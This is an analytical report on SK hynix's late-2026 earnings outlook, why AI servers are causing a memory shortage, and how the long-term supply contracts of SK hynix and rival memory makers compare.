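Analysts also asked about reports that some large customers want stacks of eight chips instead of 12. SK hynix said customers are trying to get more stacks from a limited supply of memory so they can build more AI processors. Supplying the same number of bits in shorter stacks requires more base dies and assembly work. The company said it had already planned for this, including a possible move from 12-layer HBM4 to eight-layer HBM4E. Management said larger chips would offset much of the capacity lost with the missing layers. Offsetting all of it would require 50% more capacity per chip.

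### The forecast for the fourth quarter

SK hynix expects DRAM bit shipments to rise by around 25% in the fourth quarter and NAND shipments by around 5%. The DRAM increase would exceed the increase for the whole previous year. It depends on the M15X plant reaching full capacity by the end of December and on moving faster to the 1c process in conventional DRAM. The company also plans to sell more SOCAMM, a module that puts low-power phone-type memory into AI servers.

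The company expects HBM4 to overtake HBM3E in shipments and revenue during the quarter. In NAND, it plans to have more than half of its South Korean capacity on the 321-layer process. These are forecasts, and after the ones it made in July, DRAM shipments grew as planned but NAND shipments did not.

If dollar prices and the exchange rate stayed at their third-quarter averages, the additional bits would raise revenue by about 20%. At the late-October rate of about 1,335 won to the dollar, roughly 9% below the estimated third-quarter average, they would raise it by only about 10%. Any further growth would have to come from higher prices or a larger share of more expensive products, and the company gave numerical guidance only for shipments.

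## Why is memory short, and could the shortage last until 2030?

Memory is short because cloud providers want far more of it for AI servers than suppliers had planned to make, and new plants take about three years to reach full output. SK hynix expects demand to exceed supply through 2030. The research firm TrendForce is less sure and expects prices to fall in 2028.

### Why AI servers need so much memory

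An AI server uses three kinds of memory. HBM sits beside the AI processors. Server DRAM, mostly DDR5, sits beside the ordinary processors (CPUs) that schedule the work and prepare the data. Enterprise SSDs store data that has to be kept, such as training data and saved copies of a model. SK hynix's July prospectus describes the three as interdependent, so a customer that buys more AI processors usually needs more of all three.

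HBM matters because a language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the processor must read the model's parameters from memory. The processor can usually calculate faster than the memory can deliver the parameters, so faster memory lets the model produce more text per second.

The model also has to remember the conversation. To avoid processing the whole text again for every new token, it stores intermediate results for each earlier one in what engineers call the KV cache. The cache grows with the length of the text. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model that Meta released in 2024, has 80 layers. Each layer stores two lists of 1,024 numbers per token, at two bytes a number:

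80 × 2 × 1,024 × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes per token

A conversation of 100,000 tokens therefore takes up about 33 gigabytes. Nvidia's Vera Rubin processor has 288 gigabytes of HBM4, and the model would fill about 140 of them, leaving room for four such conversations. Many newer models store less per token, but longer texts still need more memory.

AI agents make these texts much longer. An agent works on a task for minutes or hours, reading files and running programs, and much of what it reads goes into its context. While it waits for a program to finish, its cache sits idle. The operator can leave the cache in scarce HBM, delete it and recalculate it later, or move it to server DRAM or an SSD. The programs run on CPUs, which also need server DRAM. So agents add to demand for conventional DRAM and NAND as well as HBM, which fits the surge in SK hynix's server DDR5 sales.

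### What the spending forecasts measure

According to 董's transcript of the October call, Kim Woo-hyun cited a forecast that cloud providers' capital spending would grow by more than 60% in 2027 and that the power capacity approved for them would more than double. He also expected the market for AI data-centre infrastructure to grow about 40% a year until 2030. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026), published in August, forecasts slower growth in capital spending for 2027, at 50%, after 98% in 2026.

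Much of that growth comes from rising memory prices. TrendForce estimates that DRAM and NAND will account for 47% of the cloud providers' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. For every $100 they spend in 2026, $47 would go to memory and $53 to everything else. If total spending grows 50% in 2027, they would spend $150, with $102 going to memory and $48 to everything else. Memory spending would more than double, while spending on everything else would fall by about 9%. Even if total spending grew 60%, as in the forecast Kim cited, spending on everything else would be slightly lower than in 2026 at the same 68% memory share.

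That makes capital spending a poor measure of how many bits the cloud providers need. It may also limit the boom, since a company that pays this much for memory has less left to spend on the processors and buildings that use it.

Kim's forecast for bits is much lower. He expects DRAM demand to grow by a mid-twenties percentage in 2027 and NAND demand by a high-teens percentage, about the same as in 2026. These figures count only the demand that suppliers can meet, so they are close to a forecast of supply. Kim expects PC and phone shipments to fall because memory is scarce and expensive, but he expects AI servers to more than make up for the lost demand.

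### Why HBM uses so many wafers

HBM takes much more silicon per bit than DDR5. Each chip needs room for the vertical electrodes and for a very wide connection to the processor, and more chips are ruined during stacking. Micron has said that HBM3E takes about three times as much silicon per bit as DDR5 made on the same process, and that it expected a higher ratio for HBM4.

In October 2025, HBM made up about 20% of the DRAM bits SK hynix shipped. If HBM takes three times as many wafers per bit as other DRAM, it would have used 43% of the company's DRAM wafers (60 ÷ 140). At that ratio, each wafer moved from DDR5 to HBM produces two thirds fewer bits.

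Suppliers had a financial incentive to shift capacity to HBM. According to Gartner figures in SK hynix's prospectus, HBM sold for more than five times as much per gigabyte as conventional DRAM in 2025. A wafer yields fewer gigabytes of HBM, but it still brought in at least 1.7 times as much revenue, though stacking the chips added cost. The shift left less capacity for server, PC and phone memory just as cloud providers began ordering more server DRAM.

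By mid-2026, the incentive to make HBM instead of conventional DRAM had reversed. The two sold for similar prices per bit, so a wafer of HBM brought in only about a third as much as a wafer of conventional DRAM. TrendForce forecasts an HBM price of $3.84 per gigabit in 2027, about twice the recent average DRAM price of $1.90, but at those prices HBM would still bring in less per wafer. HBM's heavy use of wafers therefore explains how the shortage began better than why prices kept rising through 2026, when SK hynix moved some capacity back to DDR5.

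Plaintiffs in a US antitrust case blame the suppliers, alleging that SK hynix and other defendants conspired from about October 2022 to restrict the supply of conventional DRAM by cutting production, shifting to HBM and closing product lines. SK hynix says it will defend the case, which was at an early stage in July. The alleged conspiracy began during a slump, when each company had its own reasons to cut output, so the cuts alone don't show coordination.

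### Why finer processes help less

Memory makers used to get much of their growth in bit output by shrinking memory cells, but this is getting harder. A DRAM cell stores a bit as charge in a capacitor, and a smaller cell must still hold enough charge for the chip to read it reliably. Finer processes also need more manufacturing steps, so the same cleanroom may produce fewer wafers a month.

When analysts asked about the risk of oversupply, SK hynix's management said that more investment and more plants do not necessarily mean more supply, for these reasons and because of HBM. The engineering problem is real, though the company has an interest in making this argument because investors had been worried about overbuilding.

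A new cell design could bring a larger gain. Today's DRAM cell covers about 6F², where F is the size of the smallest feature the process can make. SK hynix is developing a 4F² cell and 3D DRAM while getting as much as it can from the 6F² design, according to 권 and 박. At the same feature size, a 4F² cell takes up a third less area, so up to 50% more cells would fit in the same space.

### The new plants

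SK hynix aims to double its wafer capacity within five years, or about 15% growth a year. To keep up with DRAM demand growing 25% a year, it would also need about 9% more bits from each wafer every year (1.25 ÷ 1.15 = 1.09).

The main projects, with the company's latest dates, are these:

| Plant | Role | Construction starts | First cleanroom opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| M15X, Cheongju | HBM and other advanced DRAM | – | October 2025 |
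| Yongin, first plant | Next-generation memory | February 2025 | First quarter of 2027 |
| M17, Cheongju | NAND | February 2027 | December 2028 |
| Yongin, second plant (Y2) | HBM and other next-generation DRAM | July 2027 | June 2029 |

Only M15X adds much output in 2026, and the first Yongin plant is next. Han (2026) reported in *SK Hynix races to open Yongin triple-deck fab in 2027* that the plant will eventually have six cleanrooms on three levels and that SK hynix was trying to finish the first cleanroom by February 2027. The company is also building plants to package HBM. It expects to complete one in Cheongju by the end of 2027 and to open the first cleanroom of another in Indiana in the second half of 2028.

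M15X took about 14 months to reach full capacity after its cleanroom opened. At that pace, M17's first cleanroom would reach full capacity in early 2030 and Y2's in August 2030. This may be one reason SK hynix's forecast runs to 2030.

SK hynix's board approved 35.2 trillion won for Y2 and 19.1 trillion for M17 on 7 August, according to *SK하이닉스, 상반기 설비투자 18.3조·연구개발 6조...반도체 투자 가속* (권, 2026). The company plans to spend the money through 2031. Both plants are part of a plan, announced in June, to invest 1,100 trillion won at three sites over the coming decades. These approvals and the 31 trillion won for the first Yongin building make up about 8% of that total. SK hynix has said it may delay or drop parts of the plan if the market changes.

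SK hynix spent 18.3 trillion won in cash on plant and equipment in the first half of 2026, 73% more than a year earlier. *SK Hynix keeps US and Japan expansion options open* (Hsiao, 2026) reported in July that the company plans to spend in the high 40 trillions of won over the full year, which leaves around 30 trillion for the second half. Management expects to spend significantly more in 2027.

SK hynix could afford to build faster. Its policy is to keep capital spending at a mid-30s percentage of sales, averaged over three years. If fourth-quarter revenue only matched the third quarter's, 2026 revenue would be about 341 trillion won, and capital spending of 48 trillion won would be 14% of sales. The delay comes from the time it takes to put up buildings, install machines and get them to produce good chips.

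SK hynix is trying to shorten that delay. It will build the shells of new plants early, open the cleanrooms in stages and install equipment as demand requires, 권 and 박 wrote. With the shells already built, it could respond to demand sooner than in past booms. It could also leave them empty, so how long the shortage lasts depends partly on what the company and its rivals decide.

### Testing the 2030 forecast

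In October 2025, SK hynix said HBM had been sold out since 2023 and forecast that supply would stay tight through 2027, Asia Business Daily reported. A year later that forecast is holding up, but it still has more than a year to run. The company's new forecast is bolder because it covers all memory and looks four years ahead instead of two. SK hynix also benefits if customers believe it, because buyers who expect a long shortage are more willing to pay high prices and sign long contracts.

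Independent forecasters expect the market to cool well before 2030. On 18 November TrendForce forecast that general-purpose DRAM prices would rise 5–10% in the first quarter of 2027, 3–8% in the second and 0–5% in each of the last two, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). That compounds to a rise of 8–31% over the year. Counterpoint expects prices to stabilise around the middle of 2027. *RAM Prices in 2027* (Pritchard, 2026) reported that TrendForce expects contract prices to fall in 2028.

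If contract prices fall for several quarters in a row, the shortage will have ended as far as profits are concerned, because a supplier with far more orders than chips has little reason to accept a lower price. Falling prices in 2028 would not strictly disprove SK hynix's forecast, however. Prices have risen so far that they could drop a long way and still be high, and some customers might still not get everything they asked for.

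Rivals' plants are due in the same period. In late 2025, Micron expected the first wafers from its new Idaho plant in mid-2027, and Samsung planned to start a fifth plant at its Pyeongtaek site in 2028. Those schedules are a year old, and SK hynix has since brought forward its own plans. China's CXMT is growing too, but it isn't rushing to undercut its rivals' prices. According to 권 (2026), in *HBM 공급난에 엔비디아·AMD 사양 조정…삼성·SK 몸값 더 오르나*, Apple tested CXMT's memory for iPhones sold in China and asked for lower prices, which CXMT reportedly refused.

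Independent forecasters have also made large mistakes in this boom. In March 2026, Gartner forecast worldwide DRAM revenue of $401 billion for the whole of 2027. According to TrendForce, DRAM suppliers took in $192.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Gartner underestimated the boom, but a forecast could just as easily be too high by a similar amount.

### Prices in November and December 2026

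Prices are still rising, though more slowly. On 1 December TrendForce expected contract prices for conventional DRAM to rise 10–15% in the fourth quarter, or 15–20% with HBM included (Yicai, *机构：北美CSP追加订单驱动，第三季度DRAM产业营收季增24.5%*, 2026). Its forecast for conventional DRAM was the same in early October, when it also forecast a 15–20% rise for NAND (Evertiq, *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens*, 2026).

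TrendForce gives two reasons why prices are rising more slowly: PC and phone makers are struggling to pay more, and price caps in long-term agreements now limit what buyers pay for nearly half of all purchases. Only the first has to do with demand. If prices for the capped half rose only 5% while the average rose 12.5%, prices for the other half would have risen 20%. The caps make the average contract price a less reliable sign of how scarce memory is, so slower increases may not mean that the shortage is easing.

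Buyers without such agreements may be having a much harder time. *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) reports that in October, industry sources expected DRAM supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30–50% for two or three quarters. That drop probably applies to smaller buyers, who get what is left after the cloud providers have taken their share. It can hardly apply to total output, since SK hynix expects to ship about 25% more DRAM bits in the fourth quarter.

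Shoppers are paying more as well. Pritchard reported that a 32-gigabyte DDR5 kit cost about $675 on average in the United States in late November and that the price was still rising. That is about $2.64 per gigabit, compared with Counterpoint's third-quarter average of $1.90 for all DRAM. Retail prices include the margins of module makers and shops and can lag behind the spot market.

### Are shorter HBM stacks a sign of weaker demand?

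Nvidia might put less memory on its processors, according to reports in August. It had planned up to one terabyte of 12-layer HBM4E for each Rubin Ultra, a processor due in the second half of 2027. *HBM 부족에 엔비디아도 사양 조정…'루빈 울트라' 메모리 축소 검토* (권, 2026) summarises a report by the technology news site The Information that Nvidia then tested at least three versions with different amounts of memory, some with only 192 or 256 gigabytes. Even 256 gigabytes is less than the current Vera Rubin has. Nvidia had not settled the final design.

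Later that month, Nvidia reportedly asked Samsung and SK hynix for more eight-layer HBM4 for Vera Rubin as well. *Nvidia shifts HBM4 mix toward 8-high as memory supply stays tight* (Wang, 2026) attributed the request to heat, packaging yields and tight memory supply. By late October, both suppliers were aiming to ship the eight-layer version in volume from the second quarter of 2027.

Investors worried that the move from 12-layer to eight-layer stacks meant weaker demand, because a processor with eight-layer stacks needs a third less HBM if the chips and the number of stacks stay the same. But on the October call, SK hynix called the change a prime example of demand overwhelming supply and said customers were requesting more than twice as much as it could provide, according to *SK하이닉스 "HBM 12단→8단 하향은 공급 부족 때문…고객 주문 2배* (권, 2026).

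The right reading depends on what limits the number of AI processors. SK hynix can make 20 stacks of 12 layers or 30 stacks of eight from 240 DRAM chips. If the limit is HBM, Nvidia can use the shorter stacks to build 50% more processors and will still buy every chip SK hynix can make. If the limit is electricity, customers' budgets or the supply of other parts, the number of processors won't rise and demand for HBM will fall.

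For Rubin Ultra, the gap could be far larger. If Nvidia gave each processor 256 gigabytes of HBM instead of a terabyte, it would have to sell four times as many processors to use the same amount of HBM. SK hynix's answer that larger chips make up for missing layers doesn't cover a cut that big.

There is also evidence that high prices are reducing demand. Lisa Su, chief executive of Nvidia's rival AMD, said on an earnings call that every customer was looking at ways to optimise memory in the current market. She said AMD could adjust the configuration where more memory did little to lower the total cost of running a task. Wang (2026), in *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise*, also linked the shift to 8-high HBM to cost. So customers probably want more HBM than they can get, but less per processor at today's prices than they had planned. Some of the lost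 demand would return if HBM became cheaper, though some might not if engineers learn to manage with less.

### Why requests can overstate demand

In an answer about HBM, SK hynix said demand was more than twice its supply, but the headline of 董's article applies that figure to demand in general. The figure measures what customers ask for, which in a shortage can be much more than they need.

Suppose three customers need 100 units of memory each and the supplier has only 240. If the supplier divides these in proportion to orders, a customer that orders 100 while the others order more will get less than an equal share of 80, so each has a reason to exaggerate. If all three order 160, total orders are 480, twice the supply. The supplier would need 100% more capacity to fill those orders, but only 25% more to meet the customers' actual needs. When that 25% arrives, orders fall from 480 to 300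 even though nobody is using less memory. If customers have built up stocks in the meantime, orders fall further. Hau Lee, V. Padmanabhan and Seungjin Whang described this kind of over-ordering in 1997 and called it shortage gaming.

A customer can also ask several suppliers for the same chips. If it needs 100 units and asks Samsung, SK hynix and Micron for 60 each, each request looks reasonable to the supplier, but the total is 180.

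Requests for HBM are probably less inflated than requests for DDR5. HBM has only a few buyers, SK hynix works with them years ahead on specific processors, and HBM left over from one generation may be of little use in the next. DDR5 modules fit many servers and are easier to stockpile. TrendForce found that contract prices rose mainly because North American cloud providers ordered additional server modules in the third quarter, after they had finished negotiating long-term agreements. The providers may have put these modules straight into new servers, or they may have been stocking up before the next price increase.

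The same uncertainty affects SK hynix's claim that its DRAM and HBM are "effectively sold out" through 2029, because the claim combines volumes under contract with volumes still under discussion. Management considers the volumes under discussion very likely to become sales because they are based on customers' specific purchase plans. But a customer that has not signed or paid a deposit can still change its plans at little cost.

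## What do SK hynix's long-term agreements commit each side to?

A customer that signs a long-term agreement (LTA) with SK hynix promises to buy memory for several years and may have to put up a deposit or other security. SK hynix promises to supply the memory at a price that follows the market within agreed limits. The contracts are not public, so most of what outsiders know about them comes from a few answers executives gave on the July and October 2026 earnings calls.

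### The disclosed terms

In October SK hynix said it had signed long-term agreements with 14 major customers, including large global cloud providers. This has sometimes been misreported as 14 cloud providers. On average, each of the 14 customers has reserved at least 3.6% of the company's capacity, though the biggest cloud providers probably account for much more.

The agreements usually run for five years, though management said in July that the length and other terms could vary with the customer and the product (Song and Choi, 2026, *LTA Contracts Typically Last 5 Years*). A long term assures the customer of supply and gives SK hynix orders that outlast the construction of a new plant. A five-year contract starting in January 2027 would end in December 2031, only 16 months after the second Yongin plant would reach full capacity if it ramps up as quickly as M15X did.

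The customer's main obligation is to buy. Under older agreements, it could order less when it needed less. 권 (2026) reported in *SK하이닉스 "LTA 통상 5년…예치금도 포함해 투자 안정성 확보* that SK hynix said in July it wanted real purchase commitments this time. SK hynix has not said whether its contracts contain a take-or-pay clause, as Micron's do.

The price terms also differ by customer and product. Under the basic arrangement, the price reflects market conditions within a range the two sides have agreed, according to 권 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "14곳과 장기공급계약…5년 넘는 계약도 요청*. A lower limit protects SK hynix if the market collapses, and an upper limit protects the customer if the shortage gets worse. The price can therefore change during a five-year contract. Industry sources told 박 that suppliers and customers renegotiate prices every year or half-year.

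Deposits give the customer a reason to keep its promise when it could buy more cheaply elsewhere. 이 (2026), in *[해설]SK하이닉스 “빅테크 메모리 수요 견조”…10개사와 LTA 계약*, described them as a way to keep the contracts in force through a downturn. SK hynix refers to "deposits and other" safeguards, so there may be other kinds. In July only some of the contracts had such safeguards, according to 박 and 권 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "10여개 고객과 5년 LTA"⋯AI 메모리 공급부족 장기화 전망[컨콜종합]*. The October statement was more general, but it doesn't establish that all 14 customers have paid a deposit.

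Much less is public about what SK hynix owes in return. It has to reserve output for these customers, so it can't sell those chips to someone who offers more. The Investor, a Korean business news site, reported in July that executives said the agreements also covered joint development of future memory. SK hynix has not said what it would owe a customer if it delivered late or couldn't make enough working chips. This is a real possibility, since its HBM4 shipments slipped in 2026.

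### How the company disclosed them

In October 2025 SK hynix said it had secured customer demand for all the DRAM and NAND it would make in 2026, according to Financial News. This did not set the price, and the company's average DRAM selling price more than tripled over the following year.

In June 2026, Micron became the first of the three large DRAM makers to publish details of the new kind of contract. 박 (2026) wrote in *안 사도 돈 낸다"...AI가 바꾼 메모리 계약의 법칙* that investors then wanted to know how many such contracts Samsung and SK hynix had signed and how large they were. The prospectus that SK hynix filed on 6 July still described the old practice of agreeing on terms at each purchase.

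Three weeks later, on the July earnings call, the company set out its LTA terms publicly for the first time. Song Hyun-jong, a president of the company, said it had finished negotiating with about ten customers and was talking to others. The prospectus and the call don't necessarily conflict, because most of the memory SK hynix had sold by then was probably sold under the old arrangements.

In July, management declined to say what share of sales the LTAs covered, but promised to keep it at an "appropriate level". Goldman Sachs put the share at about 50–60% in a comparison dated 4 August, according to 华尔街见闻's *详解存储长协* (2026), which gave 20–30% as the industry norm for 2023 to 2025.

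On 28 October SK hynix gave its own figure, saying the agreements cover 50% or more of its total production capacity in 2027 and 2028. The number of customers had risen to 14, but the company had given no earlier figure for coverage, so it is unclear whether coverage had grown since the summer.

### What "sold out through 2029" means

SK hynix made three claims about future sales on the October call, and only the first describes volume under contract.

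| Claim | What it counts | Period | Under contract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTAs cover at least half of capacity | Signed agreements | 2027 and 2028 | Yes |
| DRAM and HBM are "effectively sold out" | Signed agreements plus demand under negotiation | 2027 to 2029 | Partly |
| Some customers want more than five years | Requests and talks about extensions | After the current terms end | No |

Within hours, news coverage conflated contracted volume with expected demand. *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 물량 사실상 완판* (박, 2026) quoted the company as saying that its DRAM and HBM were sold out through 2029 "considering LTAs", although the article went on to distinguish the two. 권 and 박 published a fuller quotation later that morning, in which the company also counted demand that customers were still negotiating. The summary above 董's article says the LTAs alone sold out the company's capacity, but they cover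 little more than half of it.

The figures also cover different products and years. The 50% is a share of total capacity, which includes NAND, while the "sold out" claim excludes it. That claim extends through 2029, but SK hynix has not disclosed a contracted share for that year. Some of the 2029 output is presumably under contract, since five-year agreements signed in 2026 should still be running then.

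SK hynix intends to keep LTAs at a similar share of capacity in the longer run and use the rest flexibly as the market changes. So even if the "sold out" forecast proves right, close to half of the output may go to customers on shorter contracts, at the market price at the time, and that half is the most exposed if demand weakens.

SK hynix will need new contracts to keep the LTA share at half. If wafer capacity grows by about 15% a year as planned, it will be about 32% higher in 2030 than in 2028, and the volume under LTAs would have to grow by the same percentage.

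The longer terms under discussion may not increase what customers have to buy in 2027 or 2028, because an extension adds years at the end of a contract. The talks do suggest that some customers expect to need SK hynix's memory well into the 2030s. The company attributes their interest to its product plans and its ability to supply. However, a customer worried about shortages also has good reason to ask for a longer contract, and asking does not commit it to buy anything.

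### Do the contracts cap the price?

The August article in 华尔街见闻 reported that SK hynix had removed the industry's usual price cap from its latest contracts, so that prices could rise fully with the market. This appears to conflict with the term "range", which normally implies an upper limit.

The article attributes this claim to TrendForce, which was citing Korean media. It attributes a milder claim to Goldman Sachs, that SK hynix stood to gain more from rising conventional DRAM prices than some rivals that had accepted caps. SK hynix could gain more because it has no caps, because its caps are higher, or because it sells more memory outside LTAs.

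The company's own statement is better evidence because it is first-hand and nearly three months newer. The statement makes it unlikely that SK hynix's contracts generally lack an upper limit. But management said in the same answer that terms differ by customer and product, so a few customers may have given up the limit in return for more supply.

Both accounts could also be right if SK hynix's contracts limit how far the price can move at each renegotiation, as some memory contracts do, instead of setting a maximum price for the whole term. A price that could rise by up to 10% a quarter would stay within the agreed range each time and could still more than double in two years (1.1⁸ = 2.14). SK hynix has not said which kind of range it uses.

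Korean coverage still presents the link to market prices as the distinctive feature of SK hynix's contracts. In early December, *D램 장기계약 뜯어보니…삼성은 '선수금', SK하이닉스는 '시장가 반영'* (이, 2026) contrasted it with Samsung's use of prepayments. A strong link to the market benefits SK hynix while prices are rising. But TrendForce expects prices to fall in 2028, so the lower limit may soon matter more than the upper one. The level of neither limit is known.

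### Why HBM prices still change every year

In July, SK hynix had already agreed long-term agreements (LTAs) with about ten customers but was still negotiating its 2027 HBM terms. A five-year agreement can set how much the customer will buy and the rules for pricing it, while yearly talks settle the product and the actual price.

It would be hard to set HBM prices years in advance. SK hynix plans to mass-produce HBM4E in 2027 and is already developing technology for HBM5. In 2026, neither side can know what a stack of HBM will cost to make in 2031, how many of the chips will work, or what a processor designer will pay for it. A standard DDR5 module is easier to price by formula because the formula can follow a market price.

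SK hynix has not confirmed that its HBM contracts work this way. The annual deals might be part of the LTAs, but if they are separate, the 50% might not include HBM at all. The company has not listed Nvidia, its best-known HBM customer, among the 14, though management mentioned Nvidia when it discussed LTAs in July. In Song and Choi's English version, management spoke of "long-term contractual partnerships" with Nvidia and others, but the Korean quotation in 권 refers only to long-term cooperation.

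### Where are the deposits in the accounts?

Any large advance payments from customers should appear in SK hynix's accounts. A company paid for goods it hasn't yet delivered records a contract liability, because it owes the customer either the goods or the money, as 박 (2026) explained in *삼성전자 계약부채 8.5조 급증…글로벌 고객, 메모리 '선점'*. Samsung's contract liabilities rose by 8.5 trillion won in the second quarter of 2026, probably because of prepayments under long-term agreements.

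The figure for SK hynix stayed at around 500 billion won for a year, according to 金融界's *SK海力士和三星电子长期供货合同在财报中的披露受关注* (2026), an AI-generated item on a Chinese financial news site that cites the company's third-quarter report. That is about 0.5% of the quarter's revenue.

SK hynix says in the same item that contract liabilities and prepayments are a poor guide to the size of its LTAs, because it uses escrow, guarantees and collateral in place of prepayments, and these don't appear directly on its balance sheet. With escrow, a third party holds the customer's money. With a guarantee, a bank or another company promises to pay if the customer doesn't, and with collateral, the customer pledges assets. In each case SK hynix would normally receive money only if the customer broke the agreement, so it has no advance payment to record. A "deposit" under one of these contracts may therefore not be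 cash that SK hynix holds.

The explanation is plausible. Even at Samsung, which does take prepayments, the number of LTA customers rose from five to ten in the third quarter, while the related contract liabilities rose by only about 550 billion won. Timing may also matter, if some of SK hynix's customers don't have to pay until deliveries begin.

So the contracts could be strong even though the liability is small, but investors can't use the accounts to check. The small liability also means that SK hynix has received little cash from its customers to spend on new plants, though its large reserves mean it needs that cash less than most companies would.

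### What SK hynix has not disclosed

SK hynix has not named its LTA customers, as Lee (2026) notes in *SK하이닉스 3분기 실적, 영업이익률 80%의 돈은 어디로 가나*. Without the names, an investor can't judge how many are rich cloud providers and how many depend on raising new money to pay for AI servers. The company also hasn't published the size of the deposits or the penalties for breaking a contract, which will matter a great deal if demand falls. Confidentiality may be one reason. Samsung cited non-disclosure agreements when it declined to say how much it would receive in prepayments.

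The split of contracted capacity between products is also missing. Suppose DRAM took up 70% of SK hynix's capacity and NAND the other 30%. Contracts for half of the total could tie up 71% of the DRAM and none of the NAND, or all of the NAND and 29% of the DRAM. The two cases would protect very different amounts of DRAM revenue, which makes up roughly three quarters of the company's total. It is also unclear whether the company measures capacity in wafers or bits, which matters because HBM needs many more wafers per bit than other DRAM.

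The most important missing number is the price floor. At the third quarter's pace, SK hynix would take in about 418 trillion won a year. If the contracts covered half of that revenue, they would be worth 209 trillion won a year at current prices. Floors at half of current prices would guarantee about 105 trillion, more than the company's total annual costs of about 85 trillion at the same pace. Floors at a quarter of current prices would guarantee 52 trillion, and SK hynix would need another 33 trillion from the rest of its output to break even.

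## How do the contracts of Samsung, Micron, Sandisk and Kioxia differ?

Micron and Sandisk have published the minimum that customers must pay over the life of their contracts, which is about $100 billion for Micron and $93.9 billion for Sandisk. SK hynix has not published this figure. Samsung describes its agreements as a share of production capacity, and Kioxia has set a target for the share it wants under contract.

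On 4 August a Goldman Sachs team led by Giuni Lee compared the contracts of Samsung, SK hynix, Micron and Sandisk. It concluded that terms were moving in the suppliers' favour, with longer contracts, wider coverage, better prices and stronger obligations on buyers, according to 华尔街见闻. The table below adds Kioxia and company updates from September and October.

| Supplier | Length | Contract coverage | Price rule | Security | What is disclosed |
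|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | Five years, with a year added each year | Nearing a target of 60–70% of capacity | Floors for standard products; falls reportedly limited to 5% a quarter | Prepayments | Target share; 10 customers signed |
| Micron | Mostly 2026 to 2030; three years for carmakers | About 20% of DRAM and a third of NAND volume | Floors and caps in the largest agreements | Take-or-pay; $18 billion in deposits and $4 billion in letters of credit | Minimum of about $100 billion from 14 of 16 agreements |
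| Sandisk | Just over four years on average, five at most | About half of fiscal 2027 supply and two thirds of fiscal 2028 | Mix of fixed and variable prices | More than $11 billion in financial guarantees | Minimum of $93.9 billion from eight agreements |
| Kioxia | – | Target of 50% of 2028 NAND output | – | – | Target share |
| SK hynix | Usually five years | At least half of 2027 and 2028 capacity | Market price within an agreed range | Deposits, escrow, guarantees or collateral | Share of capacity; 14 customers signed |

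### How long the contracts last

Samsung signs five-year contracts and then tries to extend them by a year every year. A customer whose contract ends in 2030 would agree in 2027 to extend it to 2031, so it would always have about five years of supply under contract, as 박 explained. Each extension takes a new negotiation, according to The Korea Daily's *memory semiconductor LTA* (2026), so 华尔街见闻 went too far in concluding that such a contract never expires. A customer that expects a surplus can presumably refuse the extra year and let the contract expire.

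Samsung said on its 29 October earnings call that talks to extend its contracts with several customers were in their final stages, and that they wanted much more memory than it had expected. Some had also asked for more supply within the years already agreed.

Micron's agreements have a fixed end date. Most run from the start of 2026 to the end of 2030, and those with carmakers generally last three years, according to Platform Aeronaut's *MU 3Q26 transcript* of the company's June earnings call. Micron announced the agreements that month, when the five-year ones had about four and a half years left. They are still a big change for Micron, which described "substantially all" of its customer contracts as short-term in *Revenue and Customer Contract Liabilities*, a note in its accounts for the year to August 2025.

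Sandisk calls its agreements NBMs, short for "new business model". The eight it had signed by August have a weighted average length of just over four years.

### How much output they cover

The coverage figures are hard to compare because the companies measure different things. Samsung's figure is a target, measured in capacity. Micron averages its contracted volume over the term of its agreements, and Sandisk gives the share of its supply covered in two fiscal years.

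By July, Samsung had signed contracts with five large data-centre customers and was finishing talks with five AI customers. 박 wrote that people in the industry believe the first five are Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle, and that the other five may include OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and Broadcom. Samsung's management expected multi-year orders to reach 60–70% of planned capacity once all ten customers had signed.

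By the October call, Samsung had signed ten customers and was negotiating with ten more. Phone, car and network companies now wanted contracts too. But Samsung said only that it was nearing its goal of having 60–70% of capacity under contract by 2030. Perhaps the later contracts were smaller than it had expected, or it now measures the share against the larger capacity it plans to have in 2030. Without a current percentage, we can't tell how far it still has to go.

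Micron has much lower coverage. Its 16 agreements, which it calls strategic customer agreements, account for about 20% of its DRAM volume and a third of its NAND volume over the period. They are with four very large customers, three medium-sized ones and nine smaller ones in the car industry. Fortune (2026) identified the four largest as cloud providers. Micron expects about half or more of its revenue to come from such agreements once it finishes negotiating.

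At the end of September, Micron also said it had contracts for most of its 2027 HBM supply at much higher prices, according to 박 (2026) in *마이크론, 4분기 매출 73조…1년 새 4.8배 '사상 최대'*. Suppliers usually negotiate HBM a year at a time, so this doesn't show that Micron's five-year agreements cover more than they did in June.

The share of Sandisk's fiscal 2028 supply under contract rose from one third in spring to about two thirds in August, and was still about two thirds in late October. Chief financial officer Luis Visoso said Sandisk had completed two agreements during the quarter, but it had already announced both in August. He was negotiating with new customers and with existing ones that might extend their agreements. Management described a pipeline for 2030 and beyond, which includes deals it has not signed, although 华尔街见闻 wrote in the headline of its account of the call that long-term orders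 run to 2030.

Kioxia aims to put half of its 2028 NAND output under contract, a smaller share than Sandisk has already signed contracts for in fiscal 2028. Kioxia's figure is also only a target, so it doesn't show how much customers have agreed to buy.

### How the price can move

Micron's largest agreements set both a price floor and a price cap. 华尔街见闻 reported that the agreements use market prices from the second quarter of 2026 as their reference. The cap applies to existing products, which suggests that Micron can negotiate new prices for later ones.

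Micron has not published the floors, but it has said that even at those prices its gross margin would be far higher than at the peak of any past cycle. The old peaks were a little over 60%. Between March and May, Micron sold chips for $41.5 billion that cost $6.4 billion to make (Micron, 2026), so chips that sold for $100 cost about $15.40 to make. To earn a 60% gross margin on them, Micron would have to charge $38.50. If costs per bit don't change, the floors should therefore average more than 39% of that spring's prices.

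Samsung's price rule is less certain. Jaejune Kim, an executive in its memory business, said prices varied by customer and product, with a price floor for standard products. Bank of America was more specific, reporting in a note of 1 August that Samsung's contract prices could fall by no more than 5% a quarter but could rise without limit.

A limit on quarterly falls only slows a decline. A price that drops 5% every quarter is 19% lower after a year and 34% lower after two. In a long slump, Samsung would depend on the separate floor, whose level it has not disclosed.

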